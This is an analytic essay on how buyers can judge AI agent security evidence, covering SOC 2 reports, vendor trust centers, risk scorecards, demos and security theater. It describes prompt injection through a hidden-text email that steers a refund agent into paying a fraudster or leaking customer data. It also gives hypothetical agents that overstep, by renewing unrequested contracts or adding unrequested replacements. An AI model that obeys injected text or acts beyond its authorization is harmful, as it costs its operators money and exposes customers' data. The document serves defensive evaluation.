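# Safety evidence built for buyers versus safety evidence that reduces risk: the case of AI agent security

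## What a buyer of an AI agent needs to know, and what a SOC 2 report says

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out through other software. A company that buys one lets it read data and take actions, so the buyer usually wants proof of security before signing. For example, an online retailer might consider a customer support agent that would read incoming email, look up the sender's account and, where the retailer's policy allows, issue a refund. The seller offers a demonstration, a web page about its security and a long report by an accountant. Each is an artifact, meaning anything a seller gives a buyer as proof of security. The retailer has to work out how much each artifact bears on the chance that the agent will give away money or customers' data.

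### What can go wrong

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, compares three ways of handling an invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and asks someone when a detail looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice, picks among its tools and adapts when information is missing. Suppose the agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. If the vendor and the amount are within its limits, it may try to renew the subscription, which would commit the company to a contract nobody asked the agent to sign.

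The refund agent could overreach in the same way, for instance by sending an annoyed customer both a refund and a free replacement. Strangers also write its input, a problem the invoice clerk mostly doesn't have. A fraudster can send an email with white text on a white background telling the agent that a manager has approved a refund to a new card. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads make it act against the wishes of its user or operator. The attack is possible because the model receives both the retailer's instructions and the fraudster's email as text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which has authority. A similar email could ask for another customer's address. Requiring a person to approve each outgoing message may stop the reply, but as OpenAI points out for a similar agent, the agent has already read the sensitive record by then,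 and the data could still leave by other routes.

A control is a measure meant to lower a risk. The retailer could let the agent open only the account that matches the sender's address, or set the payment system to refuse any refund above $50 without a person's approval. It could also add a guardrail, which is software that screens a model's inputs and outputs and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. A guardrail is weaker than the payment limit because it can misclassify, while the limit applies regardless of why the agent requests a refund. OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, and never relying on advisory checks alone for effects that must not happen automatically.

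The same guide calls the harm still possible with the controls in place the "blast radius". If the retailer's only control is a $50 limit, a fraudster who gets 1,000 emails through can still take $50,000, so the retailer also needs a limit on the daily total.

### What the buyer cannot see

The retailer can settle some of this itself, since it sets the refund limit, but it cannot see much of the rest. A demonstration covers cases that the seller picked, and a week's trial with ordinary email reveals little about how the agent handles hostile email. Finding that out requires red teaming, which means testing a system by attacking it with permission, and a retailer may have neither the specialists nor the seller's consent.

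Other risks arise inside the seller's company. The buyer needs to know which employees can read the retailer's data, how the seller keeps customers' records separate, and which outside model provider receives the emails. OpenAI notes that when a provider runs the agent, responsibility for such matters often shifts to that provider, and the buyer may not be able to see parts of the infrastructure. *A new frontier*, a Journal of Accountancy article on accountants as evaluators of AI, says that developers rarely let outsiders check whether their proprietary systems are reliable and secure. The product can also change after the buyer signs the contract. For example, a later update may allow a connection that could only read records to alter them.

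So the retailer has to rely on evidence that others produced. To use it well, the retailer must know which systems, versions, dates and risks each audit or test covered. OpenAI suggests that buyers ask vendors for threat models (written analyses of how an attack could unfold) and past security audits. The audit a software seller is most likely to have is a SOC 2 report.

### How a SOC 2 examination works

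A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report is a licensed accountant's opinion on a service company's security controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards. Pierce (2026), an auditor who performs these examinations, describes SOC 2 in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* as the report that most online software companies are asked for during the sales process.

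The work starts with the company that wants the report. It chooses which of five categories the examination will cover. Security is the base and the other four are optional. The accounting firm Baker Tilly lists them with the AICPA's definitions, which come down to this:

- Security: protection of information and systems against unauthorized access, unauthorized disclosure and damage.
- Availability: the system is up and usable as the company's objectives require.
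- Processing integrity: the system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorized.
- Confidentiality: protection of information that the company has designated as confidential.
- Privacy: proper handling of personal information, from collection to disposal.

The company then writes a description of its system and lists the risks to its commitments to customers and its controls against those risks. Its management signs a statement that the description is fair and the controls adequate. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* (2025) is a published example. It covers the platform on which METR, a nonprofit of about 30 people, tests AI models. METR chose only the security category, and it included its production system but not the developers' sandboxes. Its controls include background checks on new employees, quarterly access reviews, and a rule that people who leave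 lose their access within three days.

Next the company chooses an accounting firm and pays it to examine all this. Only a licensed, independent firm may issue the report. Wisnieski (2026), in *SOC 2 Isn't A Software Feature, It's An Independent Attestation*, describes independence as having no financial or operational stake in the company under examination, though the fee evidently does not count as a financial stake.

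The auditor's next step depends on the type of report. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one date. The auditor judges whether the rule about leavers, as METR had set it up on August 1, 2025, would work if people followed it. A Type II report also covers how the controls operated over a period. The auditor might take a sample of the employees who left during the year and check when each one lost access. If one of them could still log in two weeks later, the auditor records an exception, meaning a case in which a control did not work as described. A Type II report lists each test and its result, and this list makes up most of the report's length. In ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), on a product that uses AI to manage contracts, the list runs to more than a hundred pages.

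The auditor's opinion comes at the front of the report. In both examples the opinion was favorable "in all material respects", and the controls gave "reasonable assurance", which is less than a guarantee. An auditor can also list exceptions and still give a favorable opinion, if they are not serious enough to undermine the whole. A buyer who reads only the opinion will miss the exceptions.

The opinion also has conditions that matter a good deal for an AI product. ContractPod Technologies hosts its product on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The auditor examined neither Azure nor the controls that customers are supposed to run themselves, and the opinion holds only if Azure's controls and the customers' controls worked. The product's AI analyst, Leah, uses technology from OpenAI and IBM, among others, yet the auditor's scope paragraph names Azure as the only outside supplier. The retailer with the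 refund agent should therefore ask which company supplies the model and whether anyone has examined how that supplier handles the emails.

A buyer also needs to check which dates a report covers. The auditor of the METR platform signed on December 16, 2025, four and a half months after the date the opinion applies to. By then METR had changed the main software it used for running tests, as the report discloses. A Type II report partly avoids this problem because it covers a period (a full year for ContractPod), but that period is also in the past. Both auditors warned that controls may become inadequate as conditions change, and conditions clearly change when an agent's seller replaces the underlying model every few months.

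### An opinion on controls

SOC 2 is an attestation, in which an accountant gives an opinion on statements that a company makes about itself. Sellers often describe themselves as "SOC 2 certified" or "SOC 2 compliant", but neither phrase is accurate. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of 'fast and easy' threaten SOC credibility* notes that examiners never use the term "compliance". In a certification, a body decides whether an organization meets a fixed standard and issues a certificate if it does. arc42's *SOC 2*, a reference entry on software quality, gives the contrasting example of ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for how an organization manages its information security. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organization manages its development and use of AI.

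Companies certified under the same standard are held to the same requirements, although the scopes of their certificates may differ. SOC 2 reports also share criteria, but each company writes its own controls to meet them, and one company's controls may be much more demanding than another's.

None of this shows the retailer how often the refund agent obeys a fraudster. The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) are for evaluating and reporting on controls. They predate the current kind of agent, and an examination under them does not measure an attack success rate. If a seller lists "we red-team the agent before every release" as a control, the auditor can check that the red teaming took place on schedule. But the auditor's opinion does not depend on whether the red team obtained refunds unless the seller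 has also written down what result is acceptable.

Of the optional categories, processing integrity comes closest to the retailer's worry about wrong refunds, since it concerns accurate and authorized processing. ContractPod Technologies chose security, availability and confidentiality, but not processing integrity. Leah picks out dates and obligations from contracts, and a legal department presumably most wants to know whether it gets them right, which the opinion does not cover.

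A SOC 2 report can cover prompt injection, because the security category includes unauthorized disclosure in general, and a leak through prompt injection is an unauthorized disclosure. Baker Tilly argues that companies can and should include AI-specific risks in a SOC 2 examination under the existing framework. A careful seller could do that today, and its report would be more useful to the retailer than one that covers only laptops and background checks. But the seller identifies the risks, so a less careful seller can leave prompt injection out, and the retailer will notice only if it reads the list of controls and looks for what is missing.

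The AICPA has begun to close the gap. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reported in October that a draft revision adds "points of focus" on prompt manipulation, model monitoring and data poisoning, which is the planting of harmful material in the data a model learns from. Companies and auditors consider points of focus, but the existing criteria do not require a company to address every one. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027, and the new criteria would apply to engagements that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies could adopt them earlier. A retailer that signs this winter will therefore most likely receive a report under the old criteria. In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*).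 Outside SOC 2, it has joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company on a certification for AI agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

### Two tests for any artifact

The retailer can ask whether a SOC 2 report, or anything else the seller hands over, distinguishes safer products from less safe ones, and whether producing it made the product safer. People tend to treat these as one question, but the answer to either can be yes when the answer to the other is no.

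Suppose five sellers of refund agents all have large customers who demand a SOC 2 report. While preparing for the examination, each seller discovers that some former employees can still log in and removes their access. This makes all five products safer, but all five sellers receive the same favorable opinion, so the reports don't help the retailer choose among them.

Now imagine that a testing firm sends the same 1,000 hostile emails to two of these agents. One issues 4 improper refunds and the other 150. Neither seller changes anything afterwards. The test made no product safer, yet it tells the retailer which agent to buy, at least as far as those 1,000 emails resemble what real fraudsters will send. Here the retailer lowers its own risk by choosing well, and a buyer who never sees the result gains nothing. (The likelihood ratio, which is how much more often secure products have a given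 artifact than insecure ones do, puts a number on this first question.)

SOC 2 audits plausibly lead sellers to improve their security, but the evidence so far is testimony. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, told the Journal of Accountancy that companies that care about customer data "realize findings are an opportunity to improve controls". Linton is also a partner at an accounting firm, and he was describing companies that already care. A seller that wants the report only to satisfy a contract may fix as little as the auditor will accept. It is harder to argue that the auditor's opinion alone helps buyers tell more secure agents from less secure ones, because the seller sets so much of the scope and two very different agents can receive the same wording. Any details that could distinguish them are later in the report, in the list of controls and the exceptions.

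## What agent-security companies give buyers: trust centers, scores and demos

The retailer will probably see other evidence of security before it reads anyone's SOC 2 report. A salesperson can send a link to a web page about the vendor's security, point to a score from an outside firm, or show the agent withstanding a live attack on a video call. Several companies now sell this kind of evidence to agent vendors.

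### Trust centers

A trust center is a web page on which a company shows customers its security claims, certificates and reports. Superagent, a startup that sells security software for AI agents, offered to host trust centers for its customers. In October 2025 Superagent's *AI Trust Center* displayed an example with the banner "Protected & Compliant" above six panels. The panels covered prompt injection, jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), data leaks, personal and health information, connections to outside tools, and penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system). Each panel held three short statements. The prompt injection panel listed real-time detection as active and "input validation and sanitization" as enforced.

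Each panel also carried tags naming laws and standards. The prompt injection panel had tags for the EU's AI Act, ISO 42001 and SOC 2, and the data leak panel had tags for SOC 2, ISO 27001 and GDPR, the EU's data protection law. A SOC 2 tag beside a prompt injection detector means that someone has matched the detector to a SOC 2 requirement. The tag is easy to misread as a sign that an accountant examined the detector, which will have happened only if the seller listed the detector among its controls.

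The retailer mainly wants to know how many hostile emails get past the detector, but the example gave no attack success rate for any of its six areas. It did not name the language model or its version, so a visitor could not tell whether the statements still held after a change of model. It mentioned quarterly penetration tests but gave no results. The company that publishes the page also decides what the public can see. Real trust centers may have held more than the example. Superagent promised "real-time statistics" on its protections in *Skip security review calls with AI Trust Center*. But if those statistics count only the attacks a detector blocked, nobody can calculate a success rate from them, because they omit the attacks it missed.

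Superagent openly promised customers that the page would help them "close sales faster" and "get past internal compliance gatekeepers", and that compliance officers could "sign off quickly". Those officers, at the buyer's company or the builder's own, are responsible for finding problems before an agent goes live. The statements on the page can still be true, but its sales purpose gives the seller a reason to leave out a failed test, because reporting one would lengthen the review.

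Superagent has since changed its products more than once. By March 2026 it was selling a "Safety Page", which it described in *A shareable page that proves AI safety*. The page named the language models and their versions and gave the date of the latest tests, which filled two of the gaps. But it showed only that the tests had "passed", and the description mentions no way to show a failed test. Superagent vouched for the contents, although the defenses on the page were its own products.

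The October 2026 guide to Superagent's public pages includes neither the Trust Center nor the Safety Page. The company's closest current offering is a badge that programmers can add to a public code repository. According to Superagent's *changelog* (2026), the badge's card shows how many proposed code changes Superagent has scanned and for how many days in a row. The company describes it as "Only safe signals, never open findings." A repository with a serious unfixed flaw can therefore display the same badge as one with no known flaws.

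In August 2026, the same month as the badge, Superagent introduced a report based on attacking a deployed agent, which is much more useful to a buyer. Superagent works through published lists of attack types, records whether each was tested, not applicable or blocked, and gives steps for reproducing any failure it confirms. The retailer could repeat those steps itself, but the report belongs to whoever ordered it, usually the seller, who may decide not to share it. The retailer should also read the findings as well as the report's status. Since October, Superagent has marked a report "Completed" once its owner has resolved every finding, and "Accepted risk" and "Won't fix" both count as resolved.

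Lakera's *Trust Center* is a more conventional example. Lakera, which belongs to the security company Check Point, sells protection and red teaming for agents. In November 2026 its page listed certifications separately for each product: ISO 27001, SOC 2 Type II and HIPAA (the US health privacy law) for its agent protection, but only ISO 27001 for its red teaming. The separate lists are useful because a buyer might otherwise assume that one SOC 2 report covered everything. Most of the rest of the page is about the company, including its cyber insurance, disaster recovery plan and AI policy. The page gives no figure for how many attacks Lakera's product stops, but customers mostly consult such pages to decide whether to trust a company with their data, and the contents are better suited to that than to judging how well the product works.

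### What sellers gain, and what buyers gain

Sellers have a reasonable case for these pages. According to Superagent, every large prospect usually schedules its own security call, where the seller's engineers present the same SOC 2 report and answer the same questions, which delays each deal by weeks. Publishing the answers once spares both sides that work. It also helps small buyers, since an online retailer with 20 employees might never get an hour with the seller's engineers but can read the same page as a bank.

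Superagent also argues that a public page sets a company apart from competitors that keep their security behind confidentiality agreements. This is partly right, because hardly anyone can challenge an answer in a private questionnaire. If a seller publicly claims to run penetration tests every quarter, a former employee who knows otherwise can object. A researcher who finds an advertised detector switched off can do the same. But people can only challenge a claim that is specific enough to be false. "Quarterly tests conducted" is specific enough, whereas "Behavioral guardrails implemented", another line from the 2025 example, would be true of almost any filter, however bad.

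An artifact also loses its value in a sale over time. Superagent's co-founder Pelaseyed (2025) wrote in *SOC-2 is table stakes now. Here's what actually matters for AI products* that a SOC 2 report no longer distinguishes a seller, because compliance-automation software has made the reports common. A page of unverified statements is cheaper to produce than a SOC 2 report, so any distinction it brings will presumably fade sooner.

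### Scores based on documents

A scorecard reduces a product's security to a number, grade or ranking. The retailer could use scorecards to compare five refund agents in a minute, if they measure something the retailer cares about.

The most detailed scorecard for agents comes from Adversa AI, a company that sells agent security. In *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov (2026) scored 100 agents on how easily an attacker could compromise them (attack surface), how much damage would follow (blast radius) and how good their defenses are. According to Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction*, an automated AI pipeline collects sellers' documentation, records of known software flaws and published research, then computes the scores and checks them against the evidence. People review whatever the pipeline flags and approve the final list. Nobody attacked the agents to produce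 the scores, and Adversa AI cautions on the project's home page, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security*, that the quadrant is "not a penetration test or hands-on security audit".

The attack surface score, A, combines ten factors. The agent's ability to run tools counts for 15% and its exposure to outside data for 14%, with the other eight between 7% and 12%. Each factor starts at 0 to 4 points, and up to 2 more are added if there is published evidence of an attack or flaw in that particular agent, to a maximum of 5. Blast radius, B, combines six factors, of which code execution and network access weigh most at 20% each. Both scores run from 1 to 10. The defense score, D, is the sum of 0 to 3 points for each of five kinds of control, so it runs from 0 to 15. The overall score is then

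AIRQ score = B × (A × D/7 + 5) / (A + 5)

Higher scores are better, and Adversa suggests reading 6 or more as "minimal risk" and anything under 3 as "critical risk". But the formula multiplies everything by blast radius (B), so if two agents have the same exposure and defenses, the one that can do more damage gets a better score. Suppose two agents both have an attack surface of 5. One has no defenses and a blast radius of 9, so it scores 9 × 5/10 = 4.5, or "medium risk". The other has adequate defenses (D = 7) and a blast radius of 3.5, but it scores 3.5, or "high risk".

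Adversa deliberately made the formula penalize agents that can do little, because it wants the score to reflect how much capability a company can take on with matching defenses. That might suit a company deciding how ambitious to be with agents. A retailer that wants to lose as little money as possible should ignore the overall score and look at B and D separately.

The defense score also depends on how much a seller publishes. A control can earn 3 points only if outsiders can verify it, 2 if the seller has documented it in technical detail, and 1 if the pipeline has to infer it from the agent's design. Neelou and colleagues report that only 17% of the defense points they awarded rest on public evidence, meaning published research, code that anyone can inspect, or documented compliance. They classify the other 83% as not publicly verifiable, though the defenses behind those points may still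 exist and work. Because documented compliance counts as public evidence, even the defenses behind the 17% may not have been independently attacked. A seller that keeps strong defenses secret will score lower than it deserves, as Adversa concedes. An agent that no researcher has studied will look less exposed than one that many have studied, so Neelou and colleagues advise buyers to read a clean record as "unexamined".

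They also found that, across the 100 agents, the correlation between the seller's certificates and the agent's defenses was near zero. (They left out monitoring, because their rules for the top monitoring score already require a certificate.) This fits how a SOC 2 examination works, since the auditor mostly looks at the company rather than the agent. But the defense scores come from documents and cover only the default settings, so the finding concerns the defenses that sellers describe and ship switched on. Finding out whether certified sellers' agents resist attacks any better would require testing them with attacks.

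Adversa AI gives the report away, and its announcement, *The AI risk quadrant for agents*, appears on a site that invites readers to book a demo. Some contributors work for other security vendors, including Cisco and CrowdStrike. Security vendors gain when buyers conclude that agents are poorly defended, and the report's conclusions are bleak. But Adversa has published every weight and rule, so a seller that thinks its score is unfair can show where the calculation went wrong.

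Trust3, a company that sells software for governing data and AI, takes its evidence from inside the customer's systems. *Trust3 AI Launches Trustscore for AI Agent Risk Rating* (2026), a press release carried by TechIntelPro, describes a single score for each agent a company runs, covering security, safety, compliance and accountability. The score comes with Trust3's product, which can also enforce fixes when a score falls below a threshold. This has an advantage over Adversa's method because it assesses the agent as the customer has set it up. But the release does not say how the score is weighted and does not mention attacks. Its main evidence is an unnamed bank with more than 300 agents, some of which had been storing Social Security numbers without access controls. Trust3 says the bank was "audit-ready" after buying the product. The controls the bank added may well have reduced its risk,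 but that is little evidence that the score is accurate.

### Scores based on attacks

*Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduced a scorecard for more than 40 language models from the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a nonprofit industry group. The CSA tested each model with over 1,000 prompts for reliability and over 200 attack prompts, then graded it from A to F. The grades covered only the models, so a refund agent could run on a model with an A and still have a payment tool with no limit.

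In June 2026, Catteddu (2026) announced in *RiskRubric Updates* that RiskRubric would extend to agents and the servers that connect them to tools, on a new platform planned for the third quarter. The CSA also changed the weights. Security still counts most, but its share fell from 25% to 20%. The CSA replaced the category for vendor reputation, which had counted for 5%, with one for excessive agency, meaning that a product exceeds its assigned limits. The new category counts for 16%, as do transparency, reliability, privacy and safety, which each used to count for 15% or 20%.

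Adding excessive agency to the score should help the retailer, whose worries include an agent that sends both a refund and a free replacement. But a product can still get a high total despite a weakness in one category. If the score is a simple weighted average, a product with 40 out of 100 for security and 90 for everything else gets 77.5 under the old weights and 80 under the new ones. The retailer would do better to check the security and excessive agency scores separately.

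A single testing engine produced the original grades. Under the new system, Deloitte Italy, PointGuard and Tumeryk each run their own tests using the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) method, and a confidence index reflects how many of them contributed to a score. They must keep the raw results for audit and get stable scores when they repeat a test. They may grade their own products or those of an affiliate if they disclose it. The CSA's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026) bases the scores on impact, likelihood and attack success rates, so the success rates missing from the trust centers at least go into the calculation. The CSA offered the core ratings free and planned to give enterprise users the full test data. It also sells training and certificate exams.

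*Introducing Lamb-Bench* (Zabihi, 2025) describes Superagent's own scorecard, in which one AI agent attacks another, a plain agent built on the model under test. The safety score is the average of the model's scores for resisting hostile prompts, protecting data and answering factual questions correctly, so knowing more physics, for example, can raise it. In the published example of a data protection test, a user types in a Social Security number, asks for help with taxes and then asks what the number was. A model that repeats the number presumably fails, even though the user already knew it. Zabihi found that no model reached 90% and concluded that sellers need extra safety layers. Superagent sells such layers, along with custom tests of a seller's own agent, so it benefits commercially from the models' low scores, though they may be accurate.

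### Demos

In a security demo, the seller sends the agent a hostile email and the buyer watches the agent ignore it. This shows that the agent blocked one attack, but it can't show how often the agent would block such attacks, which determines the buyer's losses.

Suppose an agent gives in to one in five hostile emails. It will still pass a demo that uses one randomly chosen email four times out of five. A better agent that gives in to one in a hundred will pass 99 times out of 100. A pass is therefore only about 1.24 times as likely with the better agent (a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.80), so it should barely change the retailer's mind. To be 95% confident that an agent gives in less than 5% of the time, the retailer would have to see it resist 59 randomly chosen hostile emails in a row. In practice the seller picks the email and has probably tried it beforehand, so even a very weak agent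 will pass.

A demo's setup may also make the agent look safer than it is. Neelou and colleagues recommend scoring every agent twice, with its optional features on and with them off, and remark that vendors' demos default to whichever setup is less exposed. For example, an agent that isn't connected to the payment system can't issue a bad refund, even if it reads an email containing instructions to do so.

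Demos are better at showing the retailer that a flaw exists, because one successful attack proves it. A demo is also good evidence about a fixed rule. If the payment system refuses a $51 refund because the limit is $50, it will refuse the next one too, as long as nobody changes the setting. A seller can make a guardrail demo more convincing by first running the attack with the guardrail off. If the agent ignores the email anyway, the guardrail has contributed nothing. Superagent applies a similar standard to software fixes, counting one as verified only if the same attack works on the old version and fails on the new one for the expected reason. It also warns customers that a failed attack alone doesn't prove an application is unaffected.

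### How many sellers publish test results

The few examples so far can't show what most sellers do. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. It found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a developer's report on a system's abilities and risks) that covered the agent as well as the underlying model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the language model underneath.

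Compliance documents were much easier to find. Only five of the 30 agents had no compliance standard on record. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the case studies, lets companies build agents for business tasks. HubSpot has a trust center and lists certifications including SOC 2. It also discloses that an outside firm did a penetration test, but not the method or the results. Staufer and colleagues call this pattern typical of products sold to businesses. Those products had the largest share of missing safety information, at 66% of the fields, compared with 44% for chat products.

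Developers may have run tests without publishing the results. HubSpot, for example, may well show its penetration test to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The index relied on public sources, and although every developer had four weeks to correct the entries, only four sent substantive comments. It also left out specialized products, so most refund agents wouldn't have qualified. Still, the index covers some of the best-known agents on the market, and a buyer who wants test results for one will usually have to ask for them.

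The table below shows what the retailer gets from each type of artifact. The entries describe the examples above, except those for the SOC 2 report and the demo.

| Artifact | Who made it | What they tested | Which version | When | Would a failure show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II report | Accounting firm that the seller pays | Controls that the seller listed | The system as the seller describes it | A past period, often a year | Yes, as an exception in the list of tests |
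| Trust center (2025 example) | The seller, on Superagent's software | Mentions quarterly tests without details | Not given | Not given | No |
| Safety Page | The seller and Superagent, which also sold the defenses | Tests it does not describe | Model versions given | Date of last test | No, it shows only passes |
| Code badge | Superagent | Proposed code changes | The public repository | Ongoing | No, by design |
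| AI Risk Quadrant | Adversa AI | Nothing; an AI pipeline read public documents | Default settings | June 2026 | Only if someone had published it |
| Trustscore | TechIntelPro's release names Trust3, which the agent's operator pays | System activity; no attacks mentioned | The agent as the operator runs it | Ongoing | To the operator, as a lower score |
| RiskRubric (2025) | Sima's group at the CSA | The language model, with over 1,200 prompts | The named model | Monthly | Yes, as a lower grade |
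| Demo | The seller | Attacks that the seller picked | The demo setup | The day of the demo | Only if it happens live |
| Agent red-team report | Superagent, usually for the seller | The deployed agent, under attack | The agent as deployed that day | Date of the test | Yes, if the seller shares the report |

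## Why evidence can persuade without informing: security theater, ritual audits and weak signals

Superagent's example trust center displayed the words "Protected & Compliant" but gave no attack success rate, and the company expected such pages to speed up sales. Sociologists and security writers have tried to explain why people accept such evidence and why organizations keep producing it. Economists have studied how much a buyer can learn from what a seller chooses to show. This research bears on whether the retailer has reason to feel reassured.

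### Feeling secure and being secure

In *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) distinguishes feeling secure from being secure, and argues that people base most security decisions on the feeling. A seller can therefore win customers by making them safer and hoping they notice, or by only making them feel safer and hoping they don't notice the difference.

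According to Schneier, people notice whether a security measure works when they have enough good and bad outcomes to compare and emotion doesn't distort their judgment. Burglar alarms meet both conditions, because anyone can look at crime rates. A national antiterrorism system doesn't, because if no attack happened before or after it was introduced, nobody can tell whether it worked. The refund agent is somewhere in between. Refunds to fraudsters will eventually show up in the retailer's accounts, but a leaked customer address may never be discovered. Experience is therefore less likely to correct a false claim about data leaks than one about refunds.

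Schneier calls measures that produce only a feeling of security "security theater", though his definition has shifted from a measure's purpose to its effect. In *In Praise of Security Theater* (2007), he meant security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". Mother Jones' *Security Theater* (2009) quotes a later essay of his, which defines it as measures that make people feel more secure without improving their security at all, such as guards who check photo IDs in office lobbies. A web page that a seller built purely to close deals would count as theater by its purpose, even if it accurately described a payment limit that works, but the retailer's losses depend on the limit's effect.

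Schneier's 2007 essay partly defends security theater. He had visited friends in a maternity ward where every newborn wore an electronic tag that set off an alarm at the door. Strangers had abducted about 233 babies in the United States in 22 years, or about one in 375,000 births, while one baby in 145 died in infancy. The tags could hardly be worth it as protection, but they were cheap and calmed mothers whose fear far exceeded the risk. Schneier defends tamper-resistant medicine packaging on the same grounds. When people feel less safe than they are, theater can bring the feeling closer to the facts. But he adds that politicians and companies usually use it to make people feel safer than they are.

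The defense applies poorly to agents. All the mothers in the ward faced roughly the same small risk, so the same reassurance suited all of them. Refund agents differ in risk, perhaps greatly, so a badge that reassures every buyer also reassures the buyers of the worst agent. Such reassurance could correct an exaggerated fear that all buyers share, but it can't help the retailer choose between agents.

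Schneier also points out that a hospital that correctly decided against the tags might still be sued and have to face a weeping mother in front of a jury. The tags therefore give the hospital some legal protection, even if they barely make the babies safer. The retailer's compliance officer may value a SOC 2 report for a similar reason. If the agent later leaks data, the retailer can use the report to show that it asked about security.

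### Rules on paper and work in practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organizations often adopt formal rules, departments and programs because outsiders expect a proper organization to have them, and that conforming brings legitimacy, funding and protection from blame. The usual explanation had been that these structures coordinate work efficiently. One of their examples is No Smoking signs, which a building's owner needs to avoid charges of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them.

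Rules that an organization adopts to satisfy outsiders may fit its work badly. Enforcing them strictly then harms the work, but an organization that drops them loses legitimacy. Meyer and Rowan thought that many organizations keep such rules as formal policy but work differently in practice, which they called decoupling. Close inspection would expose the gap, so these organizations avoid inspection or turn it into a ceremony. They also play down data on results. In one of Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals promise to treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards go along with this because they find it easier to accept a credential than to inspect the work.

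Suppose a company that sells refund agents has a policy that a security engineer reviews every new tool connection before release, because customers ask for such a policy in their questionnaires. The company releases new versions three times a week, and the engineer approves each request in a few seconds. An auditor who samples the approvals will find a signature on every one, but the connections are about as risky as they would have been without the policy.

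Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. Employees who believe in the official picture often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupled organizations do worse overall. They also limit their argument to certain conditions, because where customers can easily judge the output, an organization's success tends to depend on its efficiency. A car is easier for a buyer to inspect than an education, and for most buyers an agent's security is currently more like the education, although red teaming could make it easier to inspect. The paper is theoretical, and its main claims are hypotheses for others to test.

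In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) doubts that audits can cure decoupling, even though an auditor can compare policy with practice. Auditing had spread in Britain and North America since the early 1980s from finance to medicine, teaching and the environment, which Power attributes to political demands for accountability. An outside auditor can rarely judge a surgeon's or a teacher's work directly, so the auditor examines the organization's own system for controlling quality, and the organization builds systems that leave records an auditor can follow. Such an audit can become a ritual in which everyone confirms that the controls exist and the records are complete, without checking how patients are doing.

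SOC 2 has the structure Power describes, but some of its records, such as who lost access and when, are close to what the customer cares about. A record that a red-team exercise took place is much further from it. Power's later work is less pessimistic about auditing than the word "ritual" suggests. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) concludes that auditing is "not inherently value-subverting" and may add value.

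Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, make a similar distinction inside companies. By "safety work" they mean activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and by "the safety of work" they mean the prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mostly a performance, which may also make the work safer. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a blog post that criticizes the paper, lists its four varieties:

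- Social: affirming that the organization values safety.
- Demonstrated: proving safety to outsiders.
- Administrative: setting and following rules.
- Physical: changing the work environment.

According to the post, none of the four captures the purpose of safety, which is to help people tackle risk. The list is still useful to the retailer because a seller with a fixed budget has to divide it between demonstrated safety, such as a trust center, and the nearest thing to physical safety, a refund limit in the payment system. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on social, demonstrated and administrative work. Physical changes were harder for them to make within the organization, and they often couldn't say what a task was for. These professionals worked in occupational safety, so security staff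 at AI companies may divide their time differently. Software engineers can change the product themselves, whereas a safety officer on a building site usually can't.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in midair and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe, most likely after overflowing during the refueling. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the inquiry and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

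Changes to the Nimrod's design in about 1969, 1979 and 1989 had created the danger. British military regulations of 2002 required a "safety case" for each type of aircraft, a document identifying the hazards that could cause a catastrophe and explaining how the operator controls them. BAE Systems, whose predecessors had made the design changes, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and the defense company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review that appears in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

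According to the review's executive summary, which a training company has republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the hot-pipe fire risk that destroyed the aircraft, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. The project team did not read the company's reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off without reading any of them. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable".

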